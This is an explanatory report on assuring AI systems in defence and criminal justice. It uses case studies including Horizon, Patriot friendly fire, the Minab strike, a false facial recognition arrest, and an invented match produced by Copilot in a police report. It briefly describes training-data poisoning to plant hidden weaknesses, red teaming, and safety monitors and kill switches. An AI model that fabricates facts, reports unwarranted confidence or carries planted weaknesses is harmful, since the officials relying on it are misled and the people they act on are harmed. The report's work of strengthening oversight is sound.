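# Assurance Requirements for AI in Defence and Criminal Justice

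## What is AI assurance, and why do defence and criminal justice demand more of it?

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is fit for a stated use, with evidence that other people can check. According to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the term comes from accountancy and later spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management. Armed forces use AI to pick out vehicles in radar and satellite images. Police forces use it to match faces, triage non-emergency calls and sift digital evidence. Assurance provides the evidence for deciding whether each system is good enough to rely on.

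The international standard on assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, defines it as grounds for justified confidence that a claim holds, as Stroud sets out in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026). The claim has to be specific enough to support or refute. "This AI is safe" is too vague, whereas "this software, on this radar, over this kind of terrain, names the right vehicle in 95 images out of 100" can be checked.

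*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, says that assurance is not a guarantee. Assurance also costs money, and more of it requires more evidence. With too little, people use a system while it is still unsafe, but if they wait too long for it, they lose the system's benefits. Dstl advises matching the effort to the risk, meaning the likelihood and consequences of a failure, and to how many copies of the system are in use and for how long. It called how much assurance is enough for a given risk "an unanswered question".

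### Testing, audit, certification and regulation

Several other activities contribute to assurance, and people often mistake one of them for the whole. Suppose an air force buys software that sorts radar images by vehicle type and flags the military ones, so that an analyst looks at those first. Testing produces data by running the software on images whose contents engineers already know and counting the right answers. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria, such as a minimum hit rate. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates both from the decision to field the system. Whoever makes that decision usually sits outside the test organisation and also weighs operational need, cost and schedule, so a system with mediocre results can go into service if the need is urgent.

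An audit is a review of whether a system or an organisation meets a policy, a standard or a law. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats auditing as one specialism within assurance. In certification, an assessor confirms in writing that a product, process or person meets set requirements. Accreditation is a check on the assessors themselves, carried out in Britain by a single national body, UKAS. Regulators make rules for their own fields and check that organisations follow them. Technical standards give everyone the same criteria to measure against, and the UK government has written that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". It later said that the standards for AI are still developing, and that a certificate issued too early could imply a consensus that does not exist.

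Stroud uses the everyday example of the MOT, the annual roadworthiness test for British cars. The car in the example passed in April 2026 even though the inspector noted a nail in one tyre and a cracked lamp. The certificate is decent evidence that the car met a minimum standard that day, but much weaker evidence that it could cross a desert in August.

### Claim, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured document that contains claims about a system, evidence for them, and the argument linking the two. When the claims are about safety, engineers call it a safety case. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), a safety case is meant to explain, in a form that stands up to challenge, why the risks of running a system in a particular setting are acceptable. The format goes back to the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. After Lord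 Cullen's report, Britain required offshore operators to show that they had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable.

For the vehicle classifier, a very small assurance case might look like this:

- Claim: over the region where the air force will fly, the software names the vehicle correctly in at least 95% of images.
- Evidence: on a public set of test images, it named 99% correctly.
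- Argument: the reasons why a score of 99% on those test images supports the claim about that region.

A high test score does not show what a system has learned to recognise. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tests this on MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern neural network scored 99.1% on it. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, where the vehicle was, and trained and tested the network on the remaining strip of background, 16 pixels wide, around the edge. It still scored 73.3%, when guessing would give 10%. The training and test images share background terrain, so the terrain alone is often enough to identify the vehicle. With only the vehicle visible, the network scored 98.5%. A network could therefore reach a high score by recognising the vehicles,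 the terrain or both.

The difference matters when the terrain changes. In a second experiment, Shaya used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, and trained the network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network was right 96.8% of the time on new images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background raised the second figure to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors. An air force that had read only the first figure would have had accurate evidence but a false claim, with no reason to think that the test terrain resembled the terrain below its aircraft.

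According to Richard and colleagues, claims without evidence give people unfounded confidence, while evidence without claims amounts to unfocused testing that may satisfy a procedure but informs nobody's judgement. They worry most about claims and evidence without a sound argument, because the paperwork looks complete and gives the appearance of assurance.

The air force could fix the classifier's case either by collecting more evidence, such as images from the region itself and tests with the background hidden, or by narrowing the claim to sandstone and bare soil, where the evidence does support it. Either way, somebody should also try to make the software fail. Dstl's rule of thumb is that a team that has found no negative evidence probably has not looked hard enough. Suppliers have little incentive to look for such evidence. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems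 for UK National Security*, found that model cards, the short documents developers publish alongside their models, typically do not separate claims from evidence, and that suppliers tend to promote the product instead of setting out its limits.

### Operating conditions and the two kinds of error

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need in real conditions. If the contract specifies 95% on MSTAR, the classifier passes verification, but it may well fail validation if the analyst's images come from a city. For conventional software, engineers can break a broad requirement down into precise ones and test each of them. Dstl points out that with machine learning, much of the requirement exists only as examples in the training data, so there is less of a specification to verify against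 and assurance depends more on validation.

Validation depends on the system's operating conditions, meaning the environments, inputs and tasks for which an authority has approved it. Engineering documents call this the operational design domain. Dstl's list of inputs to plan for includes ordinary images, images from a faulty camera and images that an attacker has altered. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which engineers trained or tested a system and the data it receives in use. Shaya's change of scene is one example. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes another. An experimental US Air Force program had performed well on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When it received images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence.

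That mismatch is a problem for human oversight, which requires that a person can understand, question, override or stop a system. An analyst who sees "90%" next to a flag has a reason not to look closely. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Conditions also change after approval, so CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the British government's digital office, describes evaluation as a set of questions to keep asking rather than a one-off proof.

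A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error. The system can wrongly flag someone or something, such as a bus it mistakes for a missile launcher (a false positive), or miss what it should have flagged (a false negative). These errors rarely do equal harm, so evaluators need to measure them separately.

How often a flag is right also depends on the base rate, the share of people or objects that really have the property the software looks for. Suppose the software catches 90% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. An analyst gives it 10,000 images, of which 10 show launchers. It flags 9 of the launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so roughly one flag in twelve is right. If 1,000 of the 10,000 images show launchers, the same software flags 900 launchers and 90 other vehicles, so ten flags in eleven are right. A supplier who quotes these percentages without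 a base rate has not told the buyer how far to trust a flag, even if the supplier tested enough images to estimate them precisely.

### What sets the two sectors apart

Other sectors need assurance too. *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025), from the British technology trade body techUK, describes defence, justice, finance, education and health as safety-critical sectors with a low appetite for risk. It gives defence the most complex risk profile and notes the intense public scrutiny that justice faces. Hospital mistakes can also kill, and banks also have to deal with fraudsters, but defence and criminal justice stand out because they combine so many of these difficulties.

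One reason these fields demand more assurance is that the state uses AI systems in them to apply force or coercion. In war, a wrong flag can contribute to a strike. In policing, it can lead to surveillance, arrest or loss of liberty. *Recital 59 High-risk AI systems in law enforcement*, part of the explanatory text of the EU AI Act, lists these harms. It also notes a significant imbalance of power and says that a poorly designed or tested system may single people out unjustly. False negatives can do harm too. For example, the European Commission classes tools that estimate the danger to a victim of domestic violence as high-risk, and a false negative from one of these can leave the victim without protection.

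People living under a drone's flight path or walking past a police camera cannot opt out of the system, as a shopper who distrusts a website can. In defence, the people affected are often foreign civilians, who get little benefit from the system and have hardly any way to complain. A person accused of a crime, by contrast, has a lawyer, a hearing and usually an appeal. Criminal justice agencies therefore have to be able to defend a result about one named individual, after the event and in front of an opponent, while armed forces mostly have to show in advance how a system will behave across a class of situations.

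Much of the harm is also irreversible. Nobody can undo a mistaken strike. A court can quash a conviction but cannot give back time spent in prison, as with the British sub-postmasters jailed on the output of the Horizon accounting system. Military decisions may leave only minutes to catch an error. A prosecution takes months, but the extra time helps only if somebody goes back and checks the original output. Northumbria University's *AI for intelligence, investigations and public protection* reports a concern about "chaining", where the output of one AI system feeds another and errors build up along the way.

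Armed forces also face an enemy who tries to deceive the system. Russia laid tyres on the wings of its bombers, and a senior US military technologist confirmed that this was meant to confuse missiles that find targets by matching images, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Testing a system on pictures of clean aircraft gives little evidence of how it will perform when they are covered in tyres. An attacker may also tamper with training data to plant a hidden weakness, so Dstl recommends "red teaming", in which a team deliberately tries to break the system. Criminals hide and deceive too, but in court the lawyer for the accused is also a legitimate adversary, whose job is to attack the evidence.

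Secrecy limits that scrutiny. Publishing a weapon's weaknesses would help the enemy, and police forces protect their methods. Suppliers also protect trade secrets, which Powell and Oswald found can limit the evidence available even to the government buying the system. Allowing reviewers with security clearance to examine a system in private is a partial remedy in defence, but it does little for an accused person who needs to challenge the evidence in a hearing. Think Digital Partners' *Data quality becomes a core justice issue in digital policing era* (2026) includes a warning that investigators using opaque tools may be unable to say how they found or ranked a piece of evidence. The tool then lacks explainability, the degree to which a particular person can get the reasons for an output in a form they can use. This may also put at risk the evidence's admissibility, meaning whether a court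 will consider it.

The last difficulty is that evaluators need the true answer to score a prediction, and in both sectors that answer is often late, missing or biased. Armed forces have too few examples. Pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians, so developers generate artificial ones. After a strike, the enemy may control the area where the evidence is. Criminal justice has plenty of records, but they show whom the police stopped and arrested, not who broke the law. If a judge detains someone because of a high risk score, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Better records would cost money, and techUK found that defence has more resources for AI pilots than justice does.

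## What has happened when unproven outputs were believed?

In five well-known cases, British or American officials acted on software output that nobody had shown to be reliable enough for the purpose. The software ranged from a conventional accounting system to an AI assistant, and each case lacked a different part of the assurance case. Official bodies or court records document four of the cases in detail. Much of the public account of the fifth, the bombing of a school in the Iranian town of Minab, still comes from press reports.

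### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in its British branches around 2000. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches and had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall that a sub-postmaster could not explain, the Post Office often treated it as theft or false accounting. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions. Courts convicted about 900 people, and some went to prison. The public inquiry linked at least 13 suicides to the scandal, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*.

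In a typical case, the prosecution claimed that money was missing and offered Horizon's figures as evidence, but gave no reason to think the figures were right. It did not need to, because English law presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone showed otherwise. Sub-postmasters could rarely do so, because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of the system's faults.

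The Post Office could have found the error much earlier. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded that "a number of senior" people there had known of bugs in Horizon but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Morning Star, *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2025). The error lasted about twenty years, until a group of sub-postmasters sued. The High Court ruled on Horizon's reliability on 16 December 2019, according to the law blog obiterj (2025), and found that bugs had caused false shortfalls. Courts began to quash convictions about a year later, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more at once.

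By the end of July 2026, roughly 13,300 claimants had received about £1,666 million, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The Post Office Horizon Inquiry (2025) noted that some people had died before receiving compensation.

Horizon contained no AI, but people mistakenly trusted its output and could do the same with an AI system's. The sub-postmasters' problem might also be harder with AI, because a programmer can in principle trace a false shortfall to faulty code, whereas a neural network's errors usually have no single source. In January 2025, ministers asked in the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, and proposed that any reform should cover AI and algorithms as well as accounting programs like Horizon.

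### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

Patriot is a US Army air defence system. According to MIT Technology Review, its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computers classify each one, and the crew see the results as icons on a screen. The system also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft, a technique called identification friend or foe (IFF).

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British accident summary, quoted by The Register (2004), this happened because the aircraft was wrongly identified as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In early April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the pilot attacked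 the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

British investigators criticised the Army's classification rules, which were written to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending towards its airfield fitted them. They thought the rules should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have. They also found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's IFF transponder. It said the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. If the crew did follow procedures, those procedures were inadequate.

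The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, made the most general findings. It found that Patriot operated largely automatically, a design that suits heavy missile attacks. But over 30 days in Iraq, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two wrongful shootdowns, which killed three people, amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. That error rate might look excellent in a test report, but with so many friendly flights it still meant deaths.

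There was no evidence that the system and its crews were fit for these operating conditions. The officers controlling the missiles had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing described in GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The Army had had years to find the weaknesses behind these misidentifications, though each was over within minutes. The Board wrote that IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had pushed through a robust fix. It recommended repairing IFF, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control. It also warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Its published summary covers equipment and training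 but not redress for the families.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's military targeting platform Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That does not establish what the software contributed to the Minab strike.

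The rest of the explanation comes from officials who spoke to the press. In September 2026, a Bloomberg investigation cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to the summary by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, they listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes of a strike whose dead included at least 123 children. The headline overstates the evidence, since AI was one of several causes listed and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) added ignored warnings to the failures that officials described.

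Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a human made the final decision. These statements could all be true even if the officials are right about over-reliance on AI. Software can rank an out-of-date record exactly as its designers intended, and a person can then approve the result without checking it. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many analysts work in parallel, so we cannot tell from this average how long anyone spent on the school.

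If the officials' account is correct, the assurance case lacked evidence that the system's input data were current. Comparing the target record with a recent image might have exposed the problem, but testing how well Maven ranks targets would not have.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review. In July, members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released them. Until it does, outsiders cannot establish how long the error had gone uncorrected, who should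 have caught it or what redress the families are owed.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Detroit shop. Police had three stills from the shop's video and asked the Michigan State Police to run a facial recognition search. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), included in the court papers from the later lawsuit, gives an unusually full account of what followed. It was written for Williams's side.

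In the chosen still, a baseball cap hid part of the man's face. King estimated that his eyes were only 17 to 20 pixels apart, enough to show skin tone, sex and general appearance but not distinguishing features. Two algorithms searched about 49 million photographs, and each returned 243 candidates. King concluded that the system was set to produce a full list however weak the resemblance. A list of 243 different people had to contain at least 242 wrong names, or 243 if the thief was not in the database.

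The photo from Williams's expired driving licence came ninth on one list and did not appear on the other. Neither algorithm returned his current licence photo, which was also in the database. A third search, on an FBI system, found no candidates. King argues that these results should have made the analyst suspicious. The analyst still chose Williams as the most likely match, even though she recorded eight of the 13 facial features on her form as wholly or partly hidden. Her supervisor saw only the two photographs and approved the match within four minutes.

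The State Police sent the face recognition result to Detroit with a warning in capital letters that it was an investigative lead and not a positive identification. Detroit police then showed a line-up of six photos, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had not seen the theft and had only watched the same video. She picked Williams. In the warrant request, the detective wrote that "Face recognition came back with a hit". According to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the ACLU, which represented Williams, the detective left out information that would have shown the magistrate how weak the evidence was.

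The police had some evidence, but it supported a much weaker claim than the one they made. A resemblance in a blurry picture may be a reason to investigate someone, but it does not show that he committed the theft. The line-up added almost nothing because it relied on the same footage.

Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. Four days after the arrest, the detective accepted that Williams was not the man in the video. The false match had gone uncorrected for ten months, during which a careful comparison with the video or a check on Williams's whereabouts could have cleared him.

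Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) sets out the other terms, which the city accepted without admitting liability:

- Police may not arrest anyone, or ask for a warrant, on a facial recognition lead alone or on a lead plus a line-up. They need additional independent and reliable evidence.
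- They may not hold a line-up on the strength of a facial recognition lead alone, or show one to someone who did not witness the crime.
- The paperwork for each lead must describe the flaws in the image and list any other photos of the same person in the database. In Williams's case, this would have drawn attention to his current licence.
- Police must train their staff and audit earlier cases in which a search led to an arrest or warrant, back to 2017. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

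Detroit police ran nine searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according to BridgeDetroit. The department confirmed that it had finished the audit but did not immediately supply the findings.

### The football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, which advises the council on large events, recommended barring fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, mainly on the advice of West Midlands Police. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, and the force gave it a written report on the risks. One entry described a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023.

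There was no such match. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, told the Home Secretary in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that his inspectors had interviewed a member of the force who said the entry came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, presents the false information as the cause of the ban, but the group had already recommended the ban on 16 October, eight days before it discussed the report with the invented match. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that a police letter of 10 October also made questionable claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search. AI-generated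 material had therefore reached the group before it made its decision, although nobody has shown that the outcome would have been different without it. Cooke attributed the force's exaggerated view of the fans partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

The force's process did not require staff to confirm the source of each claim before including it in the report. Looking up West Ham's past fixtures would have exposed the invented match. Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed the force's own intelligence unit. The committee criticised the advisory group for not challenging the police enough. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 1 December and 6 January that the match had not come from AI. He corrected this on 12 January, 80 days after the group discussed the report. The committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally,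 because staff had not told him about Copilot, but it criticised his lack of curiosity. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

The fans missed the match, and the ban damaged the force's relations with Birmingham's Jewish community. The acting chief constable later apologised to the community. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford (UnHerd, 2026), and he is no longer in the post. In August 2026 the police watchdog announced that it was investigating his conduct and that of three officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026). It has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

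### What the cases have in common

Someone usually had evidence of the problem before the harm. Senior Post Office staff knew about the bugs, the US military had seen IFF fail in exercises, and the Michigan analyst had marked the image as poor. If the press reports are right, people had also given warnings that might have prevented the Minab strike. More testing would not have helped much in these cases unless somebody had the duty and authority to act on the results.

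Outputs also gained credibility as they passed from one person to the next. By the time someone had to make a decision, the caveats were gone and the output looked like an established fact. A detective called the State Police's "investigative lead" a "hit", and police treated the answer to a Copilot query as intelligence.

Several cases included a second check that was not really independent. Williams's line-up used the same footage as the search. In Birmingham, the advisory group relied on officers who had not verified their own material. A reviewer who sees only what the first person saw can catch an error in reasoning but is unlikely to notice that the source is wrong.

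Institutions often corrected errors only when outsiders forced them to. The sub-postmasters sued, and the Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about the Amsterdam claims. People accused because of a false output may be the first to know it is false. Williams, for example, repeatedly told the detectives that he was not the man in the picture. None of the institutions had an effective way to treat such a denial as evidence that the machine might be wrong.

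These five failures are limited evidence because we know of them only through somebody eventually exposing them, and they may not resemble the errors that remain hidden. Horizon's victims had each other to help expose the failure, and Williams had the video. A person who pleads guilty after a false match, or a family killed in a strike that nobody investigates, may never appear in any list of cases.

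These failures are also weak evidence of how often such systems go wrong. The ACLU knows of at least 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition result. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many searches led to arrests and how many of those arrests were correct. Detroit's police told BridgeDetroit they have no figures on the arrests or convictions that followed their searches.

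The cases also do not show that people would have done better without the machines. Witnesses misidentify strangers, and air defence crews shot down friendly aircraft long before Patriot. Patriot's automation killed three airmen, but it also helped units engage all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

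## What must armed forces show before they use an AI system?

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), sets out what a project team must show. It covers most military AI, from target recognition to language models that help with personnel work. The United States has a directive for autonomous weapons and broader principles for other military AI. International law also requires most states to check that a new weapon is lawful. None of these rules sets a pass mark, such as a minimum accuracy, so armed forces have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough.

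### Getting approval in Britain

If the British Army wanted to buy the radar software described earlier, which sorts vehicles by type, the directive would apply because it covers object recognition for surveillance. It does not cover office tools such as Microsoft Copilot when their output carries little risk, although users must still check that output. This exemption works only if people know in advance where the output will end up. For example, West Midlands Police used the answer from a Copilot search about football in a report to a safety advisory group, although the search might have looked low-risk at first.

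In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks good practice. Some important steps are only recommendations. For example, if the risk is major or worse, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get senior agreement. Even the compulsory steps allow some flexibility. The cover note calls the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to reach compliance.

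The team has to apply five ethical principles:

- Human-centricity: the team identifies everyone the software could affect, including operators, civilians and the targets of military action, and assesses the benefits and harms for each group.
- Responsibility: the team states who is accountable for the software and where people exercise control over it, for every context in which the Army will use it.
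- Understanding: everyone who works with the software understands it well enough for their own role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: the team checks the data and the model for unwanted bias. If the training images include few civilian lorries, for instance, the software could mistake them for military ones.
- Reliability: the team sets performance targets for the operating conditions and shows that the software meets them. The more harm a failure could do, the more confidence the evidence has to provide.

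The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual output in human terms, so it relies on testing to show the overall level of risk. This makes sense for an army deciding whether to rely on the software in general, but the decision then depends heavily on the tests. The tests also do little to explain why the software flagged a particular vehicle.

To show reliability, a team that is replacing an existing method can argue that the software is "globally at least equivalent", meaning no worse overall. The radar software would be compared with the analysts who now sort the images by hand, so the team can only use this argument if somebody has measured how often those analysts are wrong. Even if the error rates are equal, the pattern of errors may differ, because analysts tend to make different mistakes from one another, while every copy of the software will make the same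 one.

The team must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start, and again whenever a change in the project could alter the risks. The assessment combines the likelihood and severity of each harm into a rating, which determines who must approve the project. If the risks are minor or moderate, the organisation running the project, in this case the Army, can approve it. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments. Critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

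Teams rate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the safeguards are in place and work as intended. A dangerous system with good safeguards on paper can therefore get approval at a fairly low level. A team rating Patriot this way before 2003 could have counted its friend-or-foe signals as a working safeguard, even though they had performed poorly in exercises. Whoever approves a system needs evidence about its safeguards as well as about the AI.

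To produce the technical evidence, developers must keep three sets of data separate. They train the software on the training data and check its progress with the test data, and a separate team checks the finished model with the verification data. Where possible, the verification data should be collected separately, to avoid the problem of shared terrain that Shaya found. The team must also test the software at the limits of its operating conditions and show that it behaves safely beyond them. The directive does not specify how many tests this takes.

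Much of this evidence has to come from the supplier. According to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in October 2025 that AI bought from outside must meet the same standards as AI developed within the ministry. If the supplier's evidence falls short, the project team may have to fill the gap itself, which can be hard under existing contracts. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Britain designed its procurement system for ships, tanks and aircraft. An AI system's behaviour can change after delivery, and a buyer without rights to the data and the model may be unable to retest it.

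Sometimes a team cannot get good enough evidence, for example because the requirements are too imprecise or the software's behaviour is too unpredictable. If that leaves too much risk, the directive forbids using AI.

### Monitoring the system and approving it again

Once the software is in service, the Army must monitor its performance and the environment it operates in. The environment is often easier to check. In a war, it may take weeks to find out whether a flagged vehicle was a missile launcher, but anyone can see that the aircraft are now flying over a city instead of bare soil. When the software supports important or risky decisions, an expert should also check its output. If the software's behaviour goes outside acceptable limits, the Army must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

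Whenever the software changes, the team must test its existing abilities as well as its new ones. Neural networks are prone to "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning something new destroys something learned earlier. A network retrained to recognise a new type of launcher could get worse at recognising buses. The team must also show that the software still works after a substantial change to the hardware or operating system. If the Army wants to use it in a new context, the team has to re-examine who controls it and who is accountable.

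Each organisation within the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure all this happens. When software moves from one organisation to another, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Once a year, each organisation's executive board sends the second permanent secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The statement covers the whole organisation, so it cannot replace an assurance case for an individual system.

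### How far Britain has got

In October 2025 the ministry published *Laying the Groundwork*, a summary of these statements. It described its implementation of responsible AI as at "a formative stage". Seventeen organisations had appointed an officer. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority were not yet using AI. The biggest problem across the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Organisations also needed more consistent contract terms and were still working out how to turn the policy into practical guidance for particular uses.

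The summary reports that governance matches the level of AI activity, but this is a self-assessment. It gives no figures on how many systems went through a risk assessment, or how many of those the ministry rejected, delayed or withdrew, so readers cannot tell whether an assessment has ever led the ministry to stop a system.

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements and sorted the difficulties of applying them into eight areas. These include whether the evidence and argument are adequate, how to manage evidence, how people interact with the AI, and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, which includes an AI-generated summary. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive is a foundation, but that the ministry still needs better methods, guidance and organisational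 capabilities. Because they studied the text of the directive, their findings indicate where teams are likely to struggle but not how often.

Some of the missing guidance now exists. The law firm Burges Salmon describes an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* from the ministry's Defence AI Centre that takes each stage of a system's life in turn. The pressure to adopt AI has also grown. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that Britain's new government has committed further to its ambitions for the technology. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution* for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control.

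### AI that helps to fly an aircraft

Aviation has some of the strictest safety rules in defence. They rely on engineers verifying flight software piece by piece, which machine learning makes difficult. *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, a notice published by Britain's Military Aviation Authority on 10 October 2025, covers AI that could affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety. The notice states that it is "not currently possible to be prescriptive" about resolving these problems "without architectural mitigation".

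Architectural mitigation means designing the rest of the system so that a mistake by the AI does limited damage. For example, a neural network might choose a drone's route while a simple conventional program blocks any command that would take the drone below a safe height. Engineers can verify the simple program by the usual methods, and the drone stays above that height even if the network makes a mistake. The regulator calls such programs safety monitors. For drones that do not need full certification, it also mentions manual overrides and "kill" switches.

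The notice recommends that early projects train a model, freeze it and use it only within defined operating conditions. A system that keeps adapting in flight would be much harder to certify, because its behaviour could change after the tests. The regulator also warns that developers cannot feasibly test AI in every foreseeable condition, and that testing cannot replace a sound development process. A developer who cannot comply because no suitable standard exists must still gather evidence from trials and analysis, and keep looking for signs that the system is unsafe. For certified aircraft, the developer should agree the approach to assurance with the regulator.

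A safety monitor needs a simple rule to enforce, such as "stay above 100 metres". No simple rule can distinguish a missile launcher from a school bus, so monitors suit AI that flies an aircraft better than AI that helps to choose targets. For targeting, a monitor can restrict the area or the hours in which a weapon operates, but armed forces need other evidence that the weapon picks the right targets within those limits.

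### The American rules

In February 2020 the US defense secretary adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. A 2021 memorandum added six tenets for applying the principles, including oversight, testing and real-time monitoring, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work. Alissa Czyz, who directed a congressional review of the programme, told NPR that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

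Autonomous weapons have stricter rules. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

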